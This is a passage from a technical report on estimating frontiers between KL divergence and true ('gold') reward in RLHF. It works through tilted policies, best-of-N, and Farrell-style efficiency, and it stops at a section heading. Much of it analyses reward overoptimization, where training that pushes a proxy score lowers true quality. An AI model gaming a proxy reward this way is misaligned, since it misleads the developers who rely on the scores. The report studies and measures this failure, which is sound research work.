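# Estimating Trade-off Frontiers Between Reward Optimization and True Quality

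## What a trade-off frontier is, and why a curve of training results is not one

A trade-off frontier is the boundary of what is achievable when two goals compete. Inside the boundary, both can still improve, but on it, improving one means giving up some of the other. Economists have measured farms and firms against such boundaries since the 1950s. Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. They want a model to give better responses but also to stay close to the model they started from, because distance from the starting model roughly indicates how much general ability the training has put at risk.

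The training is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a scoring model to those choices, and train the language model to earn high scores. The scores only approximate what people want. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the true objective gets better and then gets worse when training optimizes the scores too hard. A plot of true quality against distance from the starting model therefore often rises and then falls. The fall reflects a fault in one scoring model. Many readers mistake the curve for a trade-off frontier, which has practical consequences because they then treat that fault as a limit on all training.

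### Policies, rewards and distance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The base policy, written $\pi_0$, is the model before reward optimization. The proxy reward is the learned score that training maximizes, and the gold reward, written $r$, is whatever researchers treat as true quality in an experiment.

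Human judgement would be the natural gold reward, but collecting enough of it for these measurements is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same method in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Such experiments treat the gold model's scores as true quality by definition. The gold model may in fact measure quality poorly, and the experiment would not reveal this.

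The standard measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, the divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the base policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all responses $y$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the base policy gives each of two responses half the time and the trained policy always gives the first, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. A policy that puts any probability on a response the base policy never produces has infinite divergence, so a finite KL budget buys only a reweighting of responses that were already possible.

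With many prompts, researchers can cap the divergence on each prompt separately, as in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024), or cap its average over prompts, as Aouad and colleagues do. The cap on the average is looser because it lets a policy diverge a lot on prompts where doing so raises the reward and hardly at all on the rest. The best reward under it is therefore at least as high as under separate caps.

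Two methods of increasing reward by diverging from the base policy recur throughout the literature. Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one that scores highest, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The conventional formula for its KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives about 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and only 5.9 for best-of-1,000. KL-penalized reinforcement learning changes the weights to maximize the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to the base policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the penalized problem is equivalent to maximizing reward under a fixed KL cap. Exact solutions for every value of $\lambda$ would therefore trace out the highest reward at every cap, but actual training runs do not solve the problem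 exactly.

### The highest gold reward within a budget

Fix a base policy and a gold reward. The attainable frontier at a KL budget of $K$ nats is

$$R^*(K)=\max\left\{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le K\,\right\},$$

the highest expected gold reward that any policy within $K$ nats of the base policy can have. Neither a proxy nor a training algorithm appears in the definition. As Yang and colleagues remark, the optimal policy must dominate every other alignment method by definition.

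$R^*(K)$ never falls as $K$ grows. Any policy within 2 nats of the base policy is also within 3 nats of it, so the maximum at 3 nats is at least as high as the maximum at 2 nats.

The frontier is also concave, meaning that each further nat adds no more than the nat before it. Take the best policy at budget $K_1$ and the best at budget $K_2$, and build a third policy that tosses a weighted coin for every prompt, answering from the first with probability $t$ and from the second otherwise. Its expected gold reward is the weighted average of theirs. Its KL divergence is no greater than the weighted average of theirs, for the following reason. Suppose an observer sees the coin as well as the response, and suppose the base policy tosses an identical coin and ignores it. The divergence between the two records is then exactly the weighted average. Hiding the coin throws information away, which can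 never increase a KL divergence and often reduces it. In the two-response example, the policy that always gives the first response and the policy that always gives the second each lie 0.69 nats from the base policy, yet an even mixture of them is the base policy, at a distance of zero. The mixed policy therefore fits within the averaged budget, and

$$R^*\big(tK_1+(1-t)K_2\big)\;\ge\;t\,R^*(K_1)+(1-t)\,R^*(K_2),$$

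which is what concavity means. Aouad and colleagues use the same fact about hidden randomness to check that the policies in their proofs stay within budget.

The maximum over "any policy" includes every probability distribution on responses, even those that no network of a given size could represent. A developer who can run two trained models can choose between them at random, which makes the frontier concave. The argument does not establish concavity for a developer restricted to one network of fixed design. The frontier for such networks still never falls as the budget grows, because any policy allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one. Concavity also requires quality to be an average over responses. If quality meant the level that all but the worst 0.1% of responses exceed, randomizing between two policies would not average their quality, and the argument would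 fail.

### The hill lies under the frontier

The curve in over-optimization experiments comes from a different maximization. Aouad and colleagues take the policy with the highest expected *proxy* reward within a budget of $K$ nats and define $R(K)$ as the gold reward that this policy earns. This proxy-optimized curve at first grows like the square root of $K$, then declines beyond some budget. Because the proxy-maximizing policy is within the $K$-nat budget, $R(K)$ can never exceed $R^*(K)$, but it can fall while $R^*(K)$ stays level or rises.

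A constructed example shows how far a curve of training results can be from the frontier. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The base policy gives a dull response 80% of the time, with gold and proxy rewards of 0. It gives a good one 19% of the time, with gold and proxy rewards of 1. It gives a showy but bad one 1% of the time, with a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2. The table shows the policy that exactly maximizes the proxy at each budget.

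| KL budget (nats) | Proxy reward of the proxy-optimized policy | Gold reward of the same policy | Attainable frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 2.00 | 1.39 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 4.61 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The gold reward peaks near 0.4 nats and then collapses as the showy response takes over. A developer who goes back from 0.8 nats to 0.4 gains both quality and closeness to the base policy, so this part of the curve is not a trade-off. Over the same range, the attainable frontier rises from 0.59 to 0.77, so moving further from the base policy could have improved quality, though not with this proxy.

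The part of the curve before the peak is not the frontier either. Although more gold reward requires more KL there, a better proxy would have produced more gold reward at the same KL. Even the peak gold reward of 0.35 is well below the 0.59 achievable at the same KL.

$R^*(K)$ depends only on the base policy and the gold reward, while the hill-shaped curve of training results also depends on the proxy. When Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose even though the base policy was the same.

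The literature uses "frontier" loosely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method (DPO) that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, plots a "reward-KL frontier" from 22 training runs, evaluated every 100 steps. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the word for the path that policies follow during training. The path for ordinary RLHF ends in a hook because the KL divergence overshoots and then comes back down, whereas the boundary of what is achievable could not double back in this way. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots a "Pareto frontier", the usual name for a set of points where neither goal can improve without loss to the other, but its curves are smoothed lines through the end points of finished runs, and the vertical axis is the reward model's score. These plots are useful records of what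 particular runs achieved, but they don't establish a limit on what later runs could achieve.

### Farrell's efficiency and the best-practice frontier

Economists had a similar problem with production. Most early statistical work fitted a curve through the middle of the data, which describes average producers but reveals little about how much could be produced. In 1957 the economist Michael Farrell proposed using a frontier as the benchmark instead. His basic assumption, according to Førsund and Sarafoglou's *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (2003), was that producers may operate inefficiently. Farrell's technical efficiency is the quantity of inputs that best practice would need for the observed output, divided by the quantity the producer used, with the proportions of the inputs held fixed. A farm that uses 100 hours to grow a crop that would take 80 under best practice has an efficiency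 of 0.8. Farrell's separate measure for choosing the wrong mix of inputs given their prices has no counterpart here, since KL divergence is a single input.

In training, the input is KL, which Gao and colleagues describe as "a resource to be spent", and the output is gold reward. In the constructed example, the proxy-optimized policy reaches a gold reward of 0.31 at 0.8 nats. The attainable frontier reaches the same reward at about 0.05 nats, so the policy's technical efficiency is roughly 0.05/0.8, or 0.06.

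Farrell also allowed for measurement in the other direction, which is more useful for training runs. At 0.8 nats the frontier is at 0.77, so the policy falls short by 0.46. A difference is safer than a ratio on this axis because reward scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the initial policy averages zero, and any other shift would change the ratios but not the differences. The inefficiency of a run is this vertical gap at equal KL, after allowing for noise.

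According to Førsund and Sarafoglou, Farrell started from engineering considerations but ended by recommending a frontier based on observed best practice. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) explain the difference in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*. A combustion engineer can divide the heat a device releases by the maximum the fuel could release, which is known from physics. No such maximum is known for a school, so an evaluator can only measure its "relative efficiency" by comparing it with the best results among the schools observed. Charnes and colleagues call this a somewhat less satisfactory concept. Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko (2007), in *Farrell Revisited*, describe how Farrell also based his boundary on observed results, by stretching a convex surface around the best-performing units.

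For language models, $R^*(K)$ corresponds to the heat in the fuel. The best-practice frontier is the upper boundary of the runs people have made. Apart from noise, it lies on or below the attainable frontier, and it moves up whenever someone trains a better run.

A best-practice frontier can be far below the attainable one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the attainable limit for two tasks from samples of the base model and compared it with what several methods achieved. Best-of-N came close to the limit, but DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell substantially below it at every budget tested. A best-practice frontier drawn from the trained models alone would have been well below the attainable one, and the best of those models would have looked fully efficient.

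### Four reasons a run falls short

The KL limit is the only source of shortfall that is a property of the frontier itself, so it constrains even a faultless run. In the constructed example, no policy within 0.4 nats can average more than 0.59, although the best response is worth 1. Only a larger KL budget or a different base policy would raise that maximum.

Proxy error is the loss in true quality caused by optimizing the wrong score. The example assumes perfect optimization and exact measurement, so proxy error accounts for the whole gap between the last two columns of the table.

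Poor training fails to find the policy that scores highest at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases its KL divergence without improving the proxy or gold reward. Experiments that rule out proxy error give the cleanest evidence of poor training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, PPO did worse than DPO even when it had access to the true reward. The PPO and GRPO runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues are similar evidence, since they were scored with the same reward they optimized.

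The last source is noise from the finite set of test prompts, random sampling and the random seed. It can push a measured result above the frontier as well as below it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* attributes most of the visible difference between its two algorithms to noise.

Lambert similarly lists three possible sources of the failures of early chat models: approximation error, where the reward model cannot fit people's preferences; estimation error, where it overfits the data; and optimization error in training the policy. The first two are both what this report calls proxy error. He calls it an open question which of them caused the failures, and a plot of gold reward against KL is not enough to answer it, because a run with a bad proxy and a run with a bad optimizer can land on the same point. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have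 optimized, because the algorithms use KL so differently. The definition of $R^*(K)$ still holds, since it uses KL only as a cap, but two runs at the same KL may have optimized their proxies to very different degrees.

Economists have two standard methods for estimating frontiers and shortfalls from observed producers. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) fits a boundary around the data, and stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) uses regression to separate inefficiency from noise. The nearest application to language models, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), builds on Farrell but works with accuracy and money. It divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, and takes as the frontier the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert. On this best-practice frontier, the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every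 few months between May 2024 and February 2025. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied DEA or SFA to gold reward against KL divergence, so the worked examples of those methods in later sections use constructed data.

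## Theory: the highest reward a KL budget allows

The policy that reaches the attainable frontier $R^*(K)$ has a closed form. It multiplies the base probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward, and most of the known results about the frontier follow from this formula in a few lines. The formula also removes the need to search through every policy within the budget, which would be infeasible because a language model has too many possible responses.

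### The tilted policy

Start with the penalized problem of maximizing $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The tilted policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\lambda\log Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

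$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\lambda\log Z_\lambda-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The tilted policy is therefore the unique solution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to measure how far any other policy falls short on the penalized objective. The shortfall is exactly $\lambda$ times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy.

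The tilted policy also solves the problem with a hard cap of $K$ nats, provided $\lambda$ is set so that $\pi_\lambda$ lies exactly $K$ nats from the base policy. Any other policy within $K$ nats has a lower penalized objective and no larger penalty, so its expected reward is lower. The slope of the frontier at $K$ is $\lambda$. Where $\lambda=1$, another hundredth of a nat raises the best expected reward by about 0.01.

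Yang and colleagues prove that, conversely, if a policy stays within the budget and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, it lies within $\epsilon/\lambda$ nats of the tilted policy. Two training methods that get close to the frontier at the same budget must therefore produce similar distributions of responses, although the guarantee weakens at large budgets, where $\lambda$ is small.

### The square-root ceiling

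Suppose the gold rewards of the base policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting adds $r/\lambda$ to the logarithm of the density, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{r}{\lambda}=-\frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The result is another normal distribution with the same spread, and its mean is higher by $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which here is $K=\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Eliminating $\lambda$ leaves

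$$R^*(K)-\mu=\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of two standard deviations, and a gain of four takes 8 nats.

Real rewards are not exactly normal. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ is still an upper bound whenever the base policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t(r-\mu)}]\le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. The proof takes one step from the identity above. Dropping its last term, which can only lower the right-hand side, gives

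$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\lambda K+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\lambda}\big]\;\le\;\lambda K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

This holds for every $\lambda$, and the choice $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$ makes the right-hand side smallest, at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound holds however $\pi$ was obtained, so a better algorithm can't exceed it, but a different base policy can raise it. If the base policy's rewards have a somewhat fatter "sub-gamma" upper tail, Mroueh's bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK$, where $c$ measures how fat the tail is. A base model that occasionally writes an outstanding answer therefore leaves more room for improvement than one whose answers are consistently average.

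Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an exact expression. The gain of the tilted policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\lambda\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi_\lambda)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The expression comes from averaging $\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_0)=r/\lambda-\log Z_\lambda$ under the tilted policy and under the base policy, then subtracting the second average from the first. With normal rewards the two divergences are equal, and the expression reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ again. The identity needs no assumption about tails, but it involves an average under the tilted policy, which nobody has trained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the base policy, which can be estimated from samples.

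### Four responses

In a constructed example, the base policy gives each of four responses a quarter of the time, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 1.5. At $\lambda=1$ the tilted policy weights them in the ratio $1:e:e^2:e^3$ and gives the best response 64% of the time. Its expected reward is 2.49, a gain of 0.99, at a KL divergence of 0.44 nats. The divergence in the other direction is 0.55 nats, and the two add up to the reward gain of 0.99, as the Jeffreys identity implies.

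Now suppose the proxy swaps the top two responses, scoring them 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. Optimizing this proxy assigns the same four probabilities to the responses in a different order, so the KL divergence is unchanged at every $\lambda$ and only the gold reward differs.

| $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Gold gain, tilting by the gold reward | Gold gain, tilting by the proxy | Ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ |
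|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| 0.33 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| towards 0 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.86 |

The proxy-optimized gain peaks at 0.62 near 0.7 nats and then falls to 0.50, while the attainable gain rises to 1.50. At the limit of $\log 4=1.39$ nats, each policy always gives a single response. The proxy-optimized policy gives the second-best one, even though the proxy's correlation with the gold reward is 0.8.

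The last column uses $\sigma^2=1.25$, the variance of the four rewards. The ceiling is nearly exact for small budgets but loose for large ones, because the formula doesn't include the maximum reward of 3.

### What a limited number of comparisons can support

So far the optimizer has known the gold reward exactly. In practice it knows only what annotators' comparisons reveal, and Aouad and colleagues derive a second ceiling from that. Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt, and the base policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to quality. Any policy that learns from those comparisons and stays within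 $K$ nats then satisfies

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The term in $K$ comes from the earlier argument. The reward of the chosen response is normally distributed under the base policy, so no policy within $K$ nats of the base policy gains more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The term in $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at the average. At best, then, a policy finds the top relevant response among those that annotators compared. Let $B$ be the amount by which that response beats the average, or zero if none does. For any $t>0$, $e^{tB}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(r_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared responses, of which there are on average at most $2pM$. Each of those terms averages $\exp(\sigma^2t^2/2)$, which is at least 1, so

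$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tB}]\;\le\;\log(1+2pM)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2t^2.$$

Since $e^{t\mathbb{E}[B]}\le\mathbb{E}[e^{tB}]$ by Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[B]\le\log(1+2pM)/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

With $p=0.01$, the bound levels off near 4.1 nats at a gain of $2.9\sigma$ for 3,000 comparisons, and near 8.7 nats at $4.2\sigma$ for 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by less than 50%. Label noise does not change the bound.

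The bound flattens but never falls, because a policy can stop at the plateau and leave the rest of its budget unspent.

To gauge how tight the bound is, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. As the budget and the data both grow, the resulting policy gains at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. They describe the two bounds as a factor of $\sqrt2$ apart, which is right when $M$ is very large. With $p=0.01$ and $M=300{,}000$, however, the bounds level off at values that differ by a factor of about 2. With the same $p$ and $M=3{,}000$, the condition for the construction, $p\sqrt{2M}\ge4$, fails.

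The most doubtful assumption is independence. In the model, learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers, but a reward model is useful because it generalizes. The parameter $p$ is a very rough proxy for this overlap, and nobody has measured it directly. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the plateau for 300,000 comparisons from 8.7 nats to 11.0. The predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ is therefore more credible than any particular plateau value. Aouad and colleagues tested that dependence in training sweeps.

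### How close best-of-N comes

Best-of-N also moves the base policy towards higher rewards, by a rule that looks only at rank. Replace each response by its percentile in the base policy's reward distribution. If there are no ties, the percentile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

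Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With finitely many responses, each response covers a range of percentiles. Merging that range into one response discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence. In their simplest case, with two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula for best-of-100 is off by at most 0.02 nats. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

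An overstated KL divergence makes best-of-N look less efficient than it is. In the four-response example, best-of-4 gains 1.117 at a true divergence of 0.59 nats, where the frontier is 1.128. The formula gives the same policy a divergence of 0.64 nats, where the frontier is 1.163, which makes the shortfall look about four times as large.

Best-of-N is not always this good. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N stays well below the frontier until $N$ is about 50. With $N=5$, it returns the middle response 54% of the time, because that response ranks above the most common one, even though its reward is only slightly higher. At the same KL divergence, the tilted policy keeps the middle response near its original 20% and moves probability to the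 best one. Best-of-5 therefore achieves about two thirds of the attainable reward gain.

The dependence on rank also explains why best-of-N's optimality varies with the measure of success. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate, the probability of beating a base response, but statistically suboptimal for expected reward.

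Several theorems describe when the gap in expected reward closes. Yang and colleagues study responses of $m$ independent tokens whose rewards add up. They show that if $N$ grows as $e^{m\delta}$, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted policy goes to zero. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. Both results concern divergence per token, so the total over a long response could still be large. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that for a finite $N$ and a single draw, the two policies coincide only if the reward has a fixed maximum and falls below it by an exponentially distributed amount.

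Mroueh's bound for finite $N$ needs only bounded rewards, but it contains the factor $e^{2b/\lambda}$ for rewards between $-b$ and $b$. In the four-response example, it allows best-of-2 to be almost 300 nats from the tilted policy. The better evidence for ordinary language models is the empirical finding that best-of-N came close to the limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated.

### Errors in the proxy, and other budgets

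Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the gold reward rise and then fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. The factor $e^{(r+\text{noise})/\lambda}$ is then the product of $e^{r/\lambda}$ and $e^{\text{noise}/\lambda}$, so at a given $\lambda$, tilting raises the gold reward just as it would without the noise. But some of the KL budget goes to selecting for high noise, so the gold gain is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. The curve is lower than the frontier by a constant factor, but it never turns down.

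*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this reassuring result holds for independent errors with light tails, meaning that the probability of a huge error shrinks at least exponentially, but fails completely with heavy tails. Suppose an error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ when $x$ is large. A policy that raises the chance of an error above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward and uses only about 0.0003 nats of KL. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average proxy reward by 10 would take 50 nats. Because the policy has hardly moved, its true quality has hardly changed either, as long as the gold reward itself has light tails. A KL cap therefore cannot stop the proxy reward from growing without limit while true quality stays almost the same.

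This result concerns the proxy-optimized policy and does not change $R^*(K)$. If the *gold* reward had a heavy upper tail, $R^*(K)$ would be infinite at every positive budget and the frontier would be meaningless.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its base model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Two fairly small models are weak evidence about others, and sampling is a poor way to study very rare events. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause of overoptimization.

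The more likely cause is dependence between error and quality, as Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest. The four-response proxy has this dependence, since its errors fall only on the two best responses. An unbiased proxy can fail too. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for those within one standard deviation of the mean it is noisy, though right on average. Selecting ever higher scores then picks responses from this middle band that the proxy overrates, so quality never rises more than one standard deviation above the mean.

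KL divergence tolerates rare, extreme responses because it counts the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_0-1]$, which counts the ratio itself. They obtain a guaranteed minimum for the gold gain. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

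$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the gold reward and an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, which limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder. In the four-response example at $\lambda=1$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.44 on the gold gain, and the true gain is 0.59. The same inequality caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for any reward with finite variance, including heavy-tailed ones.

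The guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the base policy, because $\chi^2$ is at least $e^K-1$. At 8.7 nats, a proxy gain of 4.2 standard deviations would guarantee an improvement only if the correlation were above 0.998. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in their language-model experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Using either penalty made a large difference, but the gap of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs.

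The budget can also be set using a Rényi divergence, one of a family that includes KL as a limiting case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a Rényi budget keeps the proxy reward bounded for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL budget can fail to do so.

### Whether anything can reach the limit

The formula for the tilted policy doesn't provide a way to run it. A language model writes one token at a time, and to follow the tilted policy it would have to multiply the base probability of each next token by

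$$\frac{h(\text{text so far plus the token})}{h(\text{text so far})},\qquad h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\,\big|\,\text{the response begins with }s\big].$$

Computing $h$ exactly means averaging over every way the response might continue.

Sampling methods avoid that computation, and some of them provably approach the frontier. Soft best-of-n draws $N$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's divergence from the resulting distribution is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/N$ nats. *ExpBoN* (2026) describes a variant whose shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially in $N$, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds numerically that a third variant, Best-of-Poisson, is almost indistinguishable from the optimum. All of them approach the frontier for the reward used to score the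 responses, which in practice is a proxy.

Larger KL divergences also require many more draws. Selecting one of $N$ draws can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log N$. Reaching 8.7 nats takes at least 6,000 draws per prompt, and reaching 30 nats takes about ten trillion.

Training can move a policy that far without drawing extra samples at inference, but these theorems do not prove that it does so efficiently, that a real network can represent the tilted policy, or that gradient descent would find it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw PPO, GRPO and DPO fall well below the limit. The cause could have been the algorithms, their settings or the network, and the theory is consistent with all of these.

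## Estimates from samples of the base policy, before any training

The tilted policy is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted, so an average under the tilted policy is a weighted average under the base policy. Anyone who can sample from the base policy and score the samples can therefore estimate the frontier without training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple developed a procedure based on this and used it to evaluate four methods of raising reward.

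### From scores to a frontier

Let $r$ be the reward that sets the weights and $r'$ the reward that measures the result. The two can be the same. For a single prompt, the gain in $r'$ from tilting by $r$ is

$$\Delta(r,r')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r']=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r',\;\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the ratio $\pi_\lambda/\pi_0$, which averages 1 under the base policy. Tilting raises $r'$ to the extent that responses with a high $r'$ are also the ones that gain probability. The KL divergence needs only the same ingredients:

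$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_0)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]}{\lambda}-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}].$$

With samples in place of expectations, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Draw $n$ responses to a prompt from the base policy and score each with $r$, and with $r'$ if it is different.
2. Pick a penalty $\lambda$ and compute the weights $w_i=e^{r_i/\lambda}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}$.
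3. Estimate the gain as $\sum_i w_i r'_i-\frac1n\sum_i r'_i$.
4. Estimate the KL divergence as $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$.
5. Average both estimates over prompts, then repeat from step 2 with other values of $\lambda$ and plot gain against KL.

The method doesn't use the probabilities of the responses, so it works even for a model that returns only text. Using one $\lambda$ for all prompts gives the highest average reward under a cap on the average KL, because $\lambda$ is the reward gained per additional nat of KL, and the best allocation of KL makes this rate equal across prompts.

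Anyone implementing the estimator should use the covariance formula above, because the formal definition in the December 4, 2026 version of the paper appears to swap $r$ and $r'$ in one term. The proof of convergence has them in the right order. The slip makes no difference when the two rewards are the same.

### What a finite sample misses

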